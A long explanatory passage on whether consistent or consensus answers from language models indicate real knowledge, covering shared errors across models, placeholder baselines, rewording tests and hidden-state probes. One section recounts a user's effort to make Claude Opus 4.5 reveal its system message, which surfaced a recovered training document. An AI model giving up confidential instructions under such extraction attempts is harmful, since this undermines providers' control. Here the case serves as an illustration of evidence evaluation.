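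When Manrique and colleagues had 15 models vote, the majority answer scored 84.3%, beating 11 of the models and the average score of about 75%. Voting therefore helps someone who doesn't know which model is best. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help, because the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which they take as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. This figure is no evidence of knowledge, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

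Some of the hardest questions show what can make different models miss the same questions. Several referred to a document that the researchers had not supplied, and one depended on a recent court ruling. On others, the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", but the models tended to choose a specific, plausible option. Many models seem to share this tendency, regardless of how much they know about Colombian law.

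Open-ended questions give models more ways to disagree, but models can still make the same errors. On MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the models reached the same wrong answer on 53% of the problems that more than one of them got wrong. Tan and colleagues found far less overlap on trivia and science questions, where Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B repeated in every sample.

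The percentages are less contradictory than they look, because the researchers counted different things:

| Study | Type of answer | Errors counted | Same wrong answer | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues | Four options | Questions that models failed | 87% | 33% per pair |
| Kim and colleagues | Four options | Both models wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly ten options | Both models wrong | 42% | 13% |
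| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Free answer to a maths problem | More than one model wrong | 53% of problems | Near 0% |
| Tan and colleagues | Short free answer | All repeated errors of one model | 9.6% | Near 0% |

The figure from Tan and colleagues includes questions that the second model answered correctly, which the other figures exclude. Suppose Llama answered 60 of every 100 questions in that figure correctly. The 9.6 errors it shared would then be 24% of the 40 it got wrong. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as shared only if Llama made it consistently, so a single answer from Llama would match Qwen's error somewhat more often than 9.6% of the time.

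The last row is still the most relevant to someone checking a repeated answer with a second model. Suppose a model repeats 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong, and a second model confirms 85% of the right ones. If it also confirms 10% of the wrong ones, 680 of the 700 confirmed answers are right, or 97%. If it instead confirms half of the wrong ones, 680 of 780 are right, or 87%. Both figures improve on the original 80%, but reaching 97% depends on the second model rarely sharing the first model's mistakes.

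### Agreement beyond chance

Random choice is also a poor baseline for multiple-choice questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 80% of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 10% to each of two others. When both are wrong, two models that choose independently in these proportions will agree 66% of the time, about the rate Kim and colleagues found with four options.

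Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models make the same errors, using 38 models and ten sets of questions. They corrected for how often each model in a pair errs and for how often wrong answers to each question match, which they estimated from the other 36 models. Their corrected score works like Cohen's kappa, with 0 meaning no more shared errors than expected. The pairs whose writing was least alike in meaning still averaged 0.14, so even they shared more errors than expected.

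They also looked for a way to choose models that share fewer errors. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended prompts in pairs, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The average score fell from 0.17 in the most similar pairs to 0.09 in the least similar. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after they allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it had the same direction on all ten sets.

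The correction helps to find pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it also removes agreement that matters to a user who wants to know whether a matching answer is right. If 80% of all models' wrong answers fall on one tempting option, a match on that option misleads the user as much as a match caused by something specific to the pair.

### Reading a second model's internal activity

Tan and colleagues used the difference between models' repeated errors to build a detector. They gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, which did not have to write an answer of its own. They then trained a probe on the second model's internal activity to predict whether the first model's answer was wrong. The final score combines this probe with one trained on the first model:

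score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose the weight λ by testing different values on separate questions. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same collection, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different collections.

The second model's size seemed to matter at least as much as its family. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised the score to 0.845, and adding the much larger Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weight was λ = 1, which ignores the first model. In that case, the detector probably improved because the larger model had more information about the answers. The method needs access to the second model's internal activity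 and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so most users of commercial chatbots can't use it.

### Why consensus works better on reasoning problems

The polling experiments seem to conflict with *LLMs as a Jury*, which found that agreement between models reliably indicated a correct answer on maths problems. Liu had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 each answer every problem once, without seeing the others' work. All four agreed on 85% of the 500 competition problems, and 99.5% of those shared answers were right.

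Liu explains this with a model that separates two kinds of correlation. The first, ρ, measures whether models tend to fail on the same problems, which they will do if some problems are simply harder. The second, *s*, is the chance that a model that fails will give one particular wrong answer that attracts the others too. For a panel of *M* models,

P(all agree on that wrong answer) = *s*^*M* × P(all are wrong)

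Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time. Liu's formulas then give these results:

| ρ | *s* | All four wrong | All four give the same wrong answer | Accuracy of unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 98% |
| 0.47 | 90% | 11% | 7.5% | 87% |
| 0.47 | 30% | 11% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The models fail together equally often in the last two rows, but in the bottom row their wrong answers vary, so the panel disagrees and the user can see that something is wrong. Unanimous answers are even more reliable there than in the top row, where the errors are independent. Agreement can therefore be informative even when errors are highly correlated, provided that the models give different wrong answers. In a yes-or-no test, *s* is always 1, which is one reason Liu could reach such different conclusions from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues.

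The type of task also matters, because a factual question, unlike a long calculation, may have one wrong answer that seems obvious. In Liu's study, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro result to its multiple-choice format, which makes wrong answers more likely to match.

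Faulty grading may explain some of the panel's unanimous errors. Liu examined the six GPQA questions that the panel unanimously got "wrong" and found that two of the answers were correct but in a different format. On the other four, the models had followed the same convention or assumption. In one case, every model gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, where the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. Using the standard unit is a reasonable default and hard to call a misconception. The panel also scored only 46% overall on MMLU-Pro, which is low for such recent models, so its 143 unanimous errors there may include more grading problems.

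The benefit of using different models also varied. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each of 674 olympiad problems. Choosing Qwen's most common answer gave 65.4% accuracy, and choosing the answer with the most support from a panel of models gave 72.6%. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the skill of the added models. When Liu compared panels of the same size with equally accurate members, mixing models improved accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on one set of 30 problems, but by at most 3.6 points on two other sets.

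On the same 30 problems, the mixed panel was right more often, but its level of agreement was a weaker indicator of whether its answer was right. Agreement within one model separated that model's right and wrong answers better, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUROC. Thirty problems are too few to settle the matter, but the result shows that a more accurate vote does not automatically provide a better confidence score.

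Counting votes also discards the models' reasoning when they disagree. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the arguments at the points where they diverged, and improved on voting by about three percentage points with small models.

### Why better models share more errors

Coming from different companies is poor evidence that two models make independent errors. On the four-option leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. More generally, models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

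Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern among judges. Strong judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average between a strong judge and a weak one was only 0.07.

Overlapping training text is one plausible cause, and it would also help explain why models could guess each other's answers about invented concepts. But errors in the answer key can produce the same pattern. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of pairs, and each strong judge independently makes real errors on another 4%. Whenever the key is wrong, both judges will usually be marked wrong together, so their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.46 even though they share no weakness. Between a strong judge and a weak one that is right about two-thirds of the time, the correlation will be only about 0.09. Both values are close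 to what Hossain and colleagues measured. They tested the effect of wrong labels on the ten weak judges, whose many real errors would hide it. The true correlation between strong judges may therefore be lower than the measured one.

On factual questions, models can also give the same wrong answer even when their training data is separate. Two models trained on different books could both learn to associate Swedish names with Sweden. If neither had stored anything about Tove Jansson, who was Finnish, both would say she came from Sweden, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

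## Which questions can separate knowledge from habit?

Someone who suspects that "Sweden" is only a default for Tove Jansson's surname can learn more by changing the question than by asking a third model. If the surname is responsible, for instance, an invented person with a similar name should get the same answer. Researchers have tried several such changes, and most of them work even with a commercial chatbot that shows nothing but its answers. In rough terms, this is what to expect:

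| Change | If the model knows the fact | If it relies on a default |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject with an invented one | The answer changes or scatters | The answer stays the same |
| Remove a passage that contains the answer | The answer stays correct | The answer often changes, sometimes to one that is just as stable |
| Reword the question | The answer stays the same | The answer may also stay the same |
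| Ask for related details | The details are stable and correct | The details scatter, unless they have defaults too |
| Choose a case where the typical answer is wrong | The answer is atypical and correct | The answer is typical and wrong |

### Removing or replacing the subject

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Other researchers had been measuring BERT's knowledge with sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ____". Cao and colleagues blanked out the names too, and compared the answers BERT favoured with and without them for 41 types of fact, including birthplace and citizenship.

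For more than half of these types, the correlation between BERT's answers with and without a name was above 0.6. The researchers had chosen the questions so that each possible answer was correct equally often, so a model that answered correctly would have spread its answers evenly. BERT instead kept favouring the answers it gave without a name. The researchers call this guided guessing, because the wording suggests the likely answers and the name has only a moderate influence.

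In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) ran a similar check on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was right 58.5% of the time. Without the passage and question, it always gave the same answer and was right 62.2% of the time. The largest version scored 62.5% with the passage and question, hardly better than always giving the more common answer.

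Replacing a person's name with a blank removes any hint the surname gives, so it can't expose a default answer that depends on the surname. A model that knows nothing about Lindgren might still answer "London" for the blank and "Sweden" for her name. An invented name keeps the hint if it resembles the real one in whatever way the model relies on. Nobody can be sure of that resemblance in advance, so trying several names is safer.

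### Measuring how much the subject matters

The comparison becomes more informative with a score:

score = ln( *p*(answer | subject) / *p*(answer | placeholder) )

This score is a form of pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated. It is zero if the subject makes no difference to the answer and positive if the subject makes the answer more likely.

Suppose a model names the birthplaces of two people with Russian names, and the placeholder is an invented person with a Russian name.

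| Answer | Probability with the real subject | Probability with the placeholder | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Chelyabinsk | 0.9 | 0.02 | 3.8 |

An agreement check would rate "Moscow" as more reliable because it appears in every sample. The score favours "Chelyabinsk" because the model gives that answer 45 times as often for this person as for an invented one, while it gives "Moscow" for almost anyone with such a name.

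But the first person may really have been born in Moscow, and the model may have stored that fact. Because no probability exceeds 1, an answer can score at most −ln *p*(answer | placeholder), which is 0.11 for "Moscow". A low score for a typical answer therefore doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact. A high score shows that the model's answer depends on the subject, but the answer can still be false. For example, the model may have confused the second person with a namesake from Chelyabinsk.

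Researchers first used such baselines to improve answers rather than to detect hallucinations. Holtzman and colleagues wanted to stop models from favoring common phrases over rarer ones in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the best option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give this a low probability because it gives a higher one to "bathtub", which is not an option. To correct for this, they divided each option's probability by its probability after a generic phrase, such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on that set of common-sense questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions.

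*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced a related method, contextual calibration, which feeds the model an input without content, such as "N/A", and adjusts the probabilities so that all options become equally likely for that input. Suppose a model sorts news articles into sport and business, and gives sport 70% when there is no article. If a real article gets 60% for sport and 40% for business, dividing each figure by its baseline and rescaling gives 39% and 61%, so the model's choice changes to business. On a real set of news articles with more topics, the method raised the largest model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% without any worked examples in the prompt.

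However, an empty input isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When the sentence and the question were both "N/A", the model favored "yes", apparently because the two texts matched. Using random words instead of "N/A" did not solve the problem on that task.

The choice of placeholder matters just as much for facts. If we replaced the person's name in the Moscow example with "this person", the probability of "Moscow" might fall to 0.02, since most people are not Russian. The score would rise from 0.11 to 3.9, and a default based on the name would look like knowledge of the individual.

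Refusals can inflate the score in a similar way. Suppose the model declines to answer 80% of the time for the invented person and says "Moscow" in 90% of its remaining answers. Counting refusals gives a baseline of 0.18 and a score of 1.7, while excluding them brings the score back to 0.11. The higher score is some evidence that the model recognises the real person, but a model can recognise someone without knowing where they were born.

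If the provider hides the probabilities, we have to estimate them from samples, and ten samples with one placeholder are too few. An answer with a probability of 2% is missing from ten samples 82% of the time, which would make the estimated baseline zero and the score infinite. Asking about 50 invented people ten times each gives 500 samples and also averages out the effects of individual names. If "Chelyabinsk" never appears, its average probability is probably below about 0.6%, and the score is at least 5.

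### Taking information away

In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) removes part of the information the model is supposed to use, rather than replacing the subject. The idea comes from the statistics of missing data, where a good method becomes less certain as more data go missing. Van Buuren gave GPT-4o mini 400 questions from SQuAD, each with its whole Wikipedia passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or no passage. The model answered each version ten times at temperature 0.7, in one to three words.

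As the passage got shorter, the answers scattered more on average, and the agreement rate fell much more slowly than accuracy did. Among 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% while the average agreement rate was still 52%. That rate is high for this group, because Van Buuren had chosen the questions partly for how much their answers scattered without the passage.

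To express how much a passage helps, the study compares the entropy *H* with the passage to the entropy *H*₀ without it:

resolution ratio = (*H*₀ − *H*) / *H*₀

For example, one question asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50. Without the passage, the model gave answers such as "Celebration of Champions" and "Legacy Game", with an entropy of about 1.33 nats. With the passage, it always said "Golden anniversary", so the entropy was zero and the ratio was 1. Across all 400 questions, the full passage removed about 80% of the entropy.

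The average doesn't show that, for some questions, the model's answers never varied when the question was repeated under the same conditions. The model answered 54 questions correctly every time, both with and without the passage. On another 41, it was always right with the passage but gave the same wrong answer every time without it. The study sets the resolution ratio to zero when there is no entropy for the passage to remove, so the ratio is zero for both groups and can't separate them. Comparing the answers given with and without the passage does separate them. For example, when asked what AFC stands for, the model said "American Football Conference" with the passage and "Asian Football Confederation" without it.

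These counts give a rough estimate of *b*, the rate of unanimity on unknown facts. On 175 questions, the model was always right with the passage but gave varied answers without it. If we treat these and the 41 as unknown, *b* is 41/216, or 19%. The true figure could be lower, because some of the 41 answers are not really errors. AFC does stand for Asian Football Confederation, and only the passage shows that the question is about American football. The true figure could also be higher, because the study counted paraphrases as different answers and so missed some agreement.

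The test also can't distinguish a stored fact from a default answer that happens to be correct, because both stay the same with and without the passage. Cutting passages short removes information unevenly, since the answer may be in the first sentence of one passage and the last sentence of another.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question is the easiest change to make because it requires no invented names or passages. In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 answered in every sample that 3691 is not prime and gave false factors such as 7 and 13. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly answered yes.

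Their method has a model write ten rewordings of a question and answer each of them. It then checks how many of the new question-and-answer pairs mean the same as the original pair. It compares whole pairs because rewording can turn a correct "yes" into a correct "no". The table compares this with sampling the original question ten times, using AUROC:

| Questions | Same question repeated | Reworded questions |
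|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Was there a senator from this state who attended this college? | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.77 |

A model could get the near-perfect scores in the first two rows by giving the same answer to every question in a set. Every number in the first set was prime, so the correct answer was always "yes", and the researchers wrote the false answers, all of them "no". A model that said "yes" to every reworded question would agree with all the correct answers and none of the false ones, scoring 1.00 without doing any arithmetic. The senator questions have the same flaw, with "no" always correct. A fair version of the first set would include numbers that aren't prime. The gains of about 0.07 on the last two sets better show how much rewording helps, and most of the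 benefit came from the first five rewordings.

A model that knows an answer should give it however the question is worded, but so should a model whose default answer depends on something the rewording leaves in place. For example, "Where was Lindgren born?" and "What is Lindgren's country of birth?" both contain the surname, which could prompt the same guess. Saynova and colleagues looked for such defaults by giving older models several wordings of each question about invented people. They kept an answer if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings. This yielded more than 8,000 prompts for GPT-2 XL and more than 9,000 for Llama 2 13B, covering about 2,000 invented facts in each model. Stable defaults are therefore easy to find, but these counts don't measure how common they are, because the researchers were deliberately collecting examples.

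Their procedure uses rewording only to remove guesses that depend on the exact phrasing. It then needs a separate check for name cues and obscure subjects to divide the remaining answers into recall and habit. Rewording also helps find errors like CHOKE, in which a model knows a fact but harmless extra text leads it to a wrong answer.

### Asking for consequences

A person who has read a book can usually say more about it than its title. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, applied this idea to invented publications. They asked six models for 1,000 titles each on topics in computer science and searched the web for exact matches. Of GPT-4's titles, 47% did not exist, and the share was higher for the other models.

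The researchers then asked each model in three separate conversations who wrote the paper, and measured how much the lists of names overlapped. They took the idea from detectives, who question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw. A model can easily repeat a false "yes" when asked whether a paper exists, but when asked who wrote it, the model has thousands of possible names to choose from. GPT-4 might name three entirely different groups of people for the same title.

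With ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, asking who wrote a work was better than asking directly whether it existed. With GPT-4 the two approaches were about equal, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the question about authorship and 0.89 for the best direct question. Combining the two approaches gave the best result for every model.

The test failed when the model also had a default answer for the related detail. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three conversations named as its authors Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. In two of three conversations, it attributed an invented book on exploratory data analysis to John Tukey, who wrote the classic on that subject. Asking about other invented titles that begin with the same words could expose these defaults. The opposite failure also occurs when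 a model has stored a real title without its authors and names different people each time.

A follow-up question should ask for something that the suspected default would not predict. If the original question was where Lindgren was born, asking which language she spoke would not help, because her name suggests that answer too. Asking for her parents' names would be better. But a model can know a writer's parents and books and still guess her birthplace, so correct answers make it more likely that the model knows the birthplace but don't prove it.

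Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, turned related questions into a score. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected about eight neighbouring facts about the correct answer. If the answer is a mathematician's name, these might concern his career. With *p* for the share of samples that answer the original question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ for the shares on the *m* neighbouring questions, the score is

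*S* = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

If the model always answers the original question correctly and its shares of correct answers on four neighbours are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.55. Multiplying the shares means that one weak neighbour lowers the score heavily, and a neighbour the model never gets right reduces it to zero.

The researchers used the neighbour score to predict which correct answers a model would still give after reading misleading text. In a pilot study, they chose 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading text, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In a milder version of the test, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the facts with the highest neighbour scores and by 28.8% for those with the lowest. The same difference appeared in the three other models they tested.

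Neighbouring facts therefore provide information that perfect agreement doesn't provide. But the score requires the correct answers in advance, so it can't detect hallucinations on new questions. It also measures how well an answer resists pressure, which is not quite the same as knowledge, because a model may have stored a fact and still have learned to defer to what it reads. Answers about well-documented subjects might also score well on both measures because the model has seen more about those subjects.

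### Cases where the typical answer is wrong

Another approach is to collect people whose birthplaces differ from what their names suggest. Suppose 80% of the people with a certain type of name were born in Russia. A model knows the birthplaces of a share *k* of them and says "Russia" for the rest. If it is equally likely to know typical and atypical birthplaces, then

accuracy on typical cases = 100%

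accuracy on atypical cases = *k*

accuracy on all cases = 80% + 20% × *k*

A model that knows 30% of the birthplaces would be right 86% of the time overall but only 30% of the time on the atypical people. We can infer from the second figure that 70% of its correct answers about typical people were lucky defaults, but not which ones.

Ordinary test sets contain many typical cases, which affected early claims about what models know. According to *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022), Poerner and colleagues argued in 2020 that models scored well because the names made the answers easy to guess. Cao and colleagues then found that BERT's accuracy was 30.4% on the standard test set and 16.5% on their own balanced one.

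Always giving the most common correct answer for each type of fact would score 22% on the standard set, only about eight percentage points below BERT. On the balanced set, the same strategy would score only 1.7%, while BERT scored 16.5%. BERT was therefore using the subjects to some extent, although name cues could account for part of the difference.

A model's default answers can make a worse question look better. When Cao and colleagues tested BERT on where people had worked, the phrase "used to work in" gave 11% accuracy, while "was born in" gave 40%. The second phrase scored higher because the places BERT associated with it matched the most common answers in the test set, not because asking about birth helped the model recall workplaces.

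This kind of test is hard to apply to a single answer, since the user would need to know the truth to tell whether the case is atypical. The assumption of equal knowledge may also be wrong. Biographers might mention an unusual birthplace more often than an ordinary one, which would make atypical facts easier to learn and cause the test to overestimate *k*.

### Why a repeated unlikely answer is stronger evidence

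Earlier calculations used one value of *b* for all unanimous answers, but *b* can differ greatly between answers. Suppose a model is asked about 10,000 people with Russian names and knows the birthplaces of 6,000. Of these, 1,200 were born in Moscow and 60 in Chelyabinsk, and the model's answers are unanimous for all of them. Among the other 4,000 people, its answers are unanimously "Moscow" for 2,000 and unanimously "Chelyabinsk" for 4.

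| Unanimous answer | From knowledge | From a default | Chance that the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 1,200 | 2,000 | 37.5% |
| Chelyabinsk | 60 | 4 | 94% |

The agreement rate is 100% in both rows. "Chelyabinsk" is better evidence because the model rarely gives that answer when it lacks the fact.

This also partly solves the problem with typical facts. A user who can't tell whether a model knows that someone was born in Moscow can ask for the date of birth or the hospital, where no single answer should dominate. As with Agrawal and colleagues' questions about authors, getting the same details each time would suggest that the model has information about the person, though not necessarily about the birthplace.

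Long answers are usually unlikely in this sense because a writer has many choices to make. If a text contains 100 points at which the model would choose the same wording 90% of the time, a second sample will use that preferred wording at all 100 points only about once in 38,000 attempts. A long text that comes back word for word therefore shows that the model had almost no alternatives at any point. But length or detail alone is not enough to show knowledge, as the repeated lottery tickets showed. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the model would produce the same text without the knowledge in question.

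### The document in Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, Richard Weiss was trying to get Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 4.5 to reveal its system message, the instructions that a provider places before a conversation. Some of its replies included a section called "soul_overview", which described how Anthropic wanted Claude to think and behave. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss's account. Weiss was used to Claude models hallucinating sections of their system messages, but regenerated this response ten times and found no differences "except for a dropped parenthetical". Weiss then investigated further and recovered the full text, which was about 14,000 tokens long.

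The matching responses were good evidence that the model was not composing a new text each time. The evidence is weaker if the temperature was low, because that makes any text more repeatable. But long texts can diverge even at temperature 0, as the answers about Richard Feynman did. Ten nearly identical responses suggest that there were few places where two wordings were almost equally likely.

Agreement between the answers could not establish where the text came from. The answers would also have matched if the model had copied a document in the system message, memorised a public text, or somehow settled on an invented text as its fixed response to such requests. Asking for sections with other made-up names would have tested the last possibility. If Claude had also produced a stable "recipe_overview", the repetition would have been much weaker evidence of knowledge. Comparing models also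 helps. *Heiliger Dankgesang*, an essay about the model, notes that as far as anyone could tell, only Opus 4.5 contained the text, which makes a stock text shared by many models less likely.

Willison saw the document before its origin was clear and held off reporting on it because nobody had confirmed it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic later said publicly that it was "based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. Her statement established that the document existed outside the model and that Anthropic had used it in training, which the ten responses could not establish.

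Askell added that the recovered versions weren't always completely accurate, though most were quite faithful to the original. A model can therefore repeat nearly the same text each time and still have some of the wording wrong. Anthropic released the full document as Claude's "constitution" on 21 January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives its length as more than 35,000 tokens, over twice that of the recovered text. Askell had said the document was still being revised, so the difference in length doesn't show how much of the training version Claude had failed to reproduce.

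## Can a model's internal activity show whether it knows?

The tests above need only a model's answers. Anyone who runs an open model can also read the numbers it computes before it answers. If a model processes a stored fact differently from a guess, they might be able to use those numbers to recognize a default answer even when every sample repeats it.

### Training and testing a probe

A model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state, and updates that list in every layer. A probe takes one of these lists as its input. In its simplest form, this small classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

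*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**x** + *b*)))

Here **x** is the hidden state. Researchers must first label the examples, for instance as right or wrong answers, or as famous or invented people. Training then adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b*, but not the language model, until *p* is high for one label and low for the other.

Hidden states have so many dimensions that a probe can fit a small training set perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on examples left out of training. They often test every layer this way and report the best score, which inflates the result again. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured this inflation using 84 athletes, some famous and some invented, and four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. When Brzezinka repeated the whole search 1,000 times with shuffled labels, the best layer's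 AUROC exceeded 0.72–0.74 in 5% of runs, so a score of 0.70 in a study of that size could easily be luck.

Even a well-tested score may reflect a quirk of the dataset. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of the answers' wording scored 0.98 without using the model. On a dataset without this flaw, two trained probes reached about 0.91, while methods that used no labels stayed near chance. On another, RAGTruth, no method did significantly better than chance. But RAGTruth tests whether an answer is faithful to documents in the prompt, so its errors need not involve missing knowledge.

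Testing a probe on a different dataset shows whether it has learned something more general. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on their own data, but one trained on a particular kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order. Training on all the datasets together gave high scores on each.

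A probe trained on one topic can fail on another for a reason as trivial as question wording. In one Bielik model, a probe that separated famous cities from invented ones scored only 0.64 on athletes. The questions about cities began with "What is" and those about people with "Who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, a probe trained on writers scored almost 1.00 on cities in every model. Probes trained on cities still scored only 0.82–0.98 on writers, so wording was not the only difference.

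A probe that works on new data may still be detecting something other than truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, points out that a model's judgement of its own answer usually matches the truth. Suppose a model judges 85% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones to be correct. A probe that detects only this judgement will have an AUROC of (0.85 + 0.70)/2, or about 0.78, and could be mistaken for a detector of truth.

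To separate correctness from belief, Lu asked four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, whether they believed their own answers to maths problems and questions about film actors. Lu trained a simple probe on right and wrong answers in one subject, then tested it in the other on right answers that a model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed, such as 197 for 14 × 14. In all eight comparisons, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

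Lu kept only questions that a model answered correctly in some of eight samples and wrongly in others, which excludes errors the model repeated in all eight. If a model also tends to endorse its repeated errors, a probe that tracks whether the model endorses an answer will miss many of those errors.

### Recognising the subject and getting the answer right

A probe can test either whether the model recognises the subject of a question or whether its answer is right. The two are easy to confuse because models answer more accurately about subjects they recognise. But when asked about the footballer Robert Lewandowski, the smaller Bielik models correctly identified him and still sometimes added a world championship he never won.

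The Bielik study tried to measure both. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka collected 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones, and asked models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters to describe each in one sentence. Brzezinka trained probes on hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer.

A second method, which needs no training, measures how widely activity spreads over the neurons in a layer. If neuron *i* has activation *a*ᵢ, its share of the activity is

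*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σ *a*ⱼ²

and 1/Σ*p*ᵢ² gives the effective number of active neurons. Four neurons with equal activations count as 4, but if their activations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, they count as only 1.7. Brzezinka expected activity to be more concentrated when a model retrieves something it knows. The study used this measure and the entropy of the shares, and reported whichever worked better.

The table compares both methods with semantic entropy from five samples. It gives the range of AUROC scores across the models for questions about athletes.

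| Comparison | Semantic entropy | Activation spread | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous or invented | 0.71–0.83 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous or obscure but real | 0.83–0.93 | 0.97–1.00 | Above 0.99 |
| Right or wrong answer | 0.78–0.87 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.58–0.93 |

Invented names might stand out only because they are unusual strings of letters. The number of tokens in a name alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61–0.68. But activation spread separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at least as well as from invented ones, so most of the signal seems to come from recognition. Although the spread measure needs no training, Brzezinka used the labels to choose the best layer. Choosing the layer on half the names and testing on the other half still gave an AUROC of 0.93–0.97.

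For correctness, semantic entropy and activation spread ranked in the opposite order. However, the semantic entropy score in the last row comes from all 126 athletes, while the activation spread and probe scores come from only the 42 famous ones, where recognition can't help much.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Under the stricter grading, the largest model was fully correct about 19 famous athletes. Suppose its answers about the other 23 and about all 84 obscure or invented athletes count as wrong. If activation spread separates the 19 from the 84 with an AUROC of 0.97 and from the 23 no better than chance, its overall score is

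(84 × 0.97 + 23 × 0.5) / 107 = 0.87

That equals semantic entropy's score for the same model, so the published figures don't show that semantic entropy detects errors better on equal terms. They do show that activation spread predicts errors about famous people poorly. The probe's results on famous people were too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion, though it reached 0.93 for the largest model.

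The two signals still carry different information. Activation spread depends only on the question, so if a model answers a question correctly twice and wrongly three times, all five answers get the same score. Semantic entropy measures how the answers vary, so it can reveal uncertainty about a detail of a famous person's life, unless every sample repeats the same made-up answer.

A recognition signal could therefore help identify answers that a model repeats by default. If a model says "Moscow" in every sample for an invented person with a Russian name, the hidden state may still show that the name is unfamiliar. The Bielik study did not test this case directly. Its one-sentence biographies gave the models many details to vary, and semantic entropy for invented athletes averaged at least 0.97 of a possible 1.61 nats in every model.

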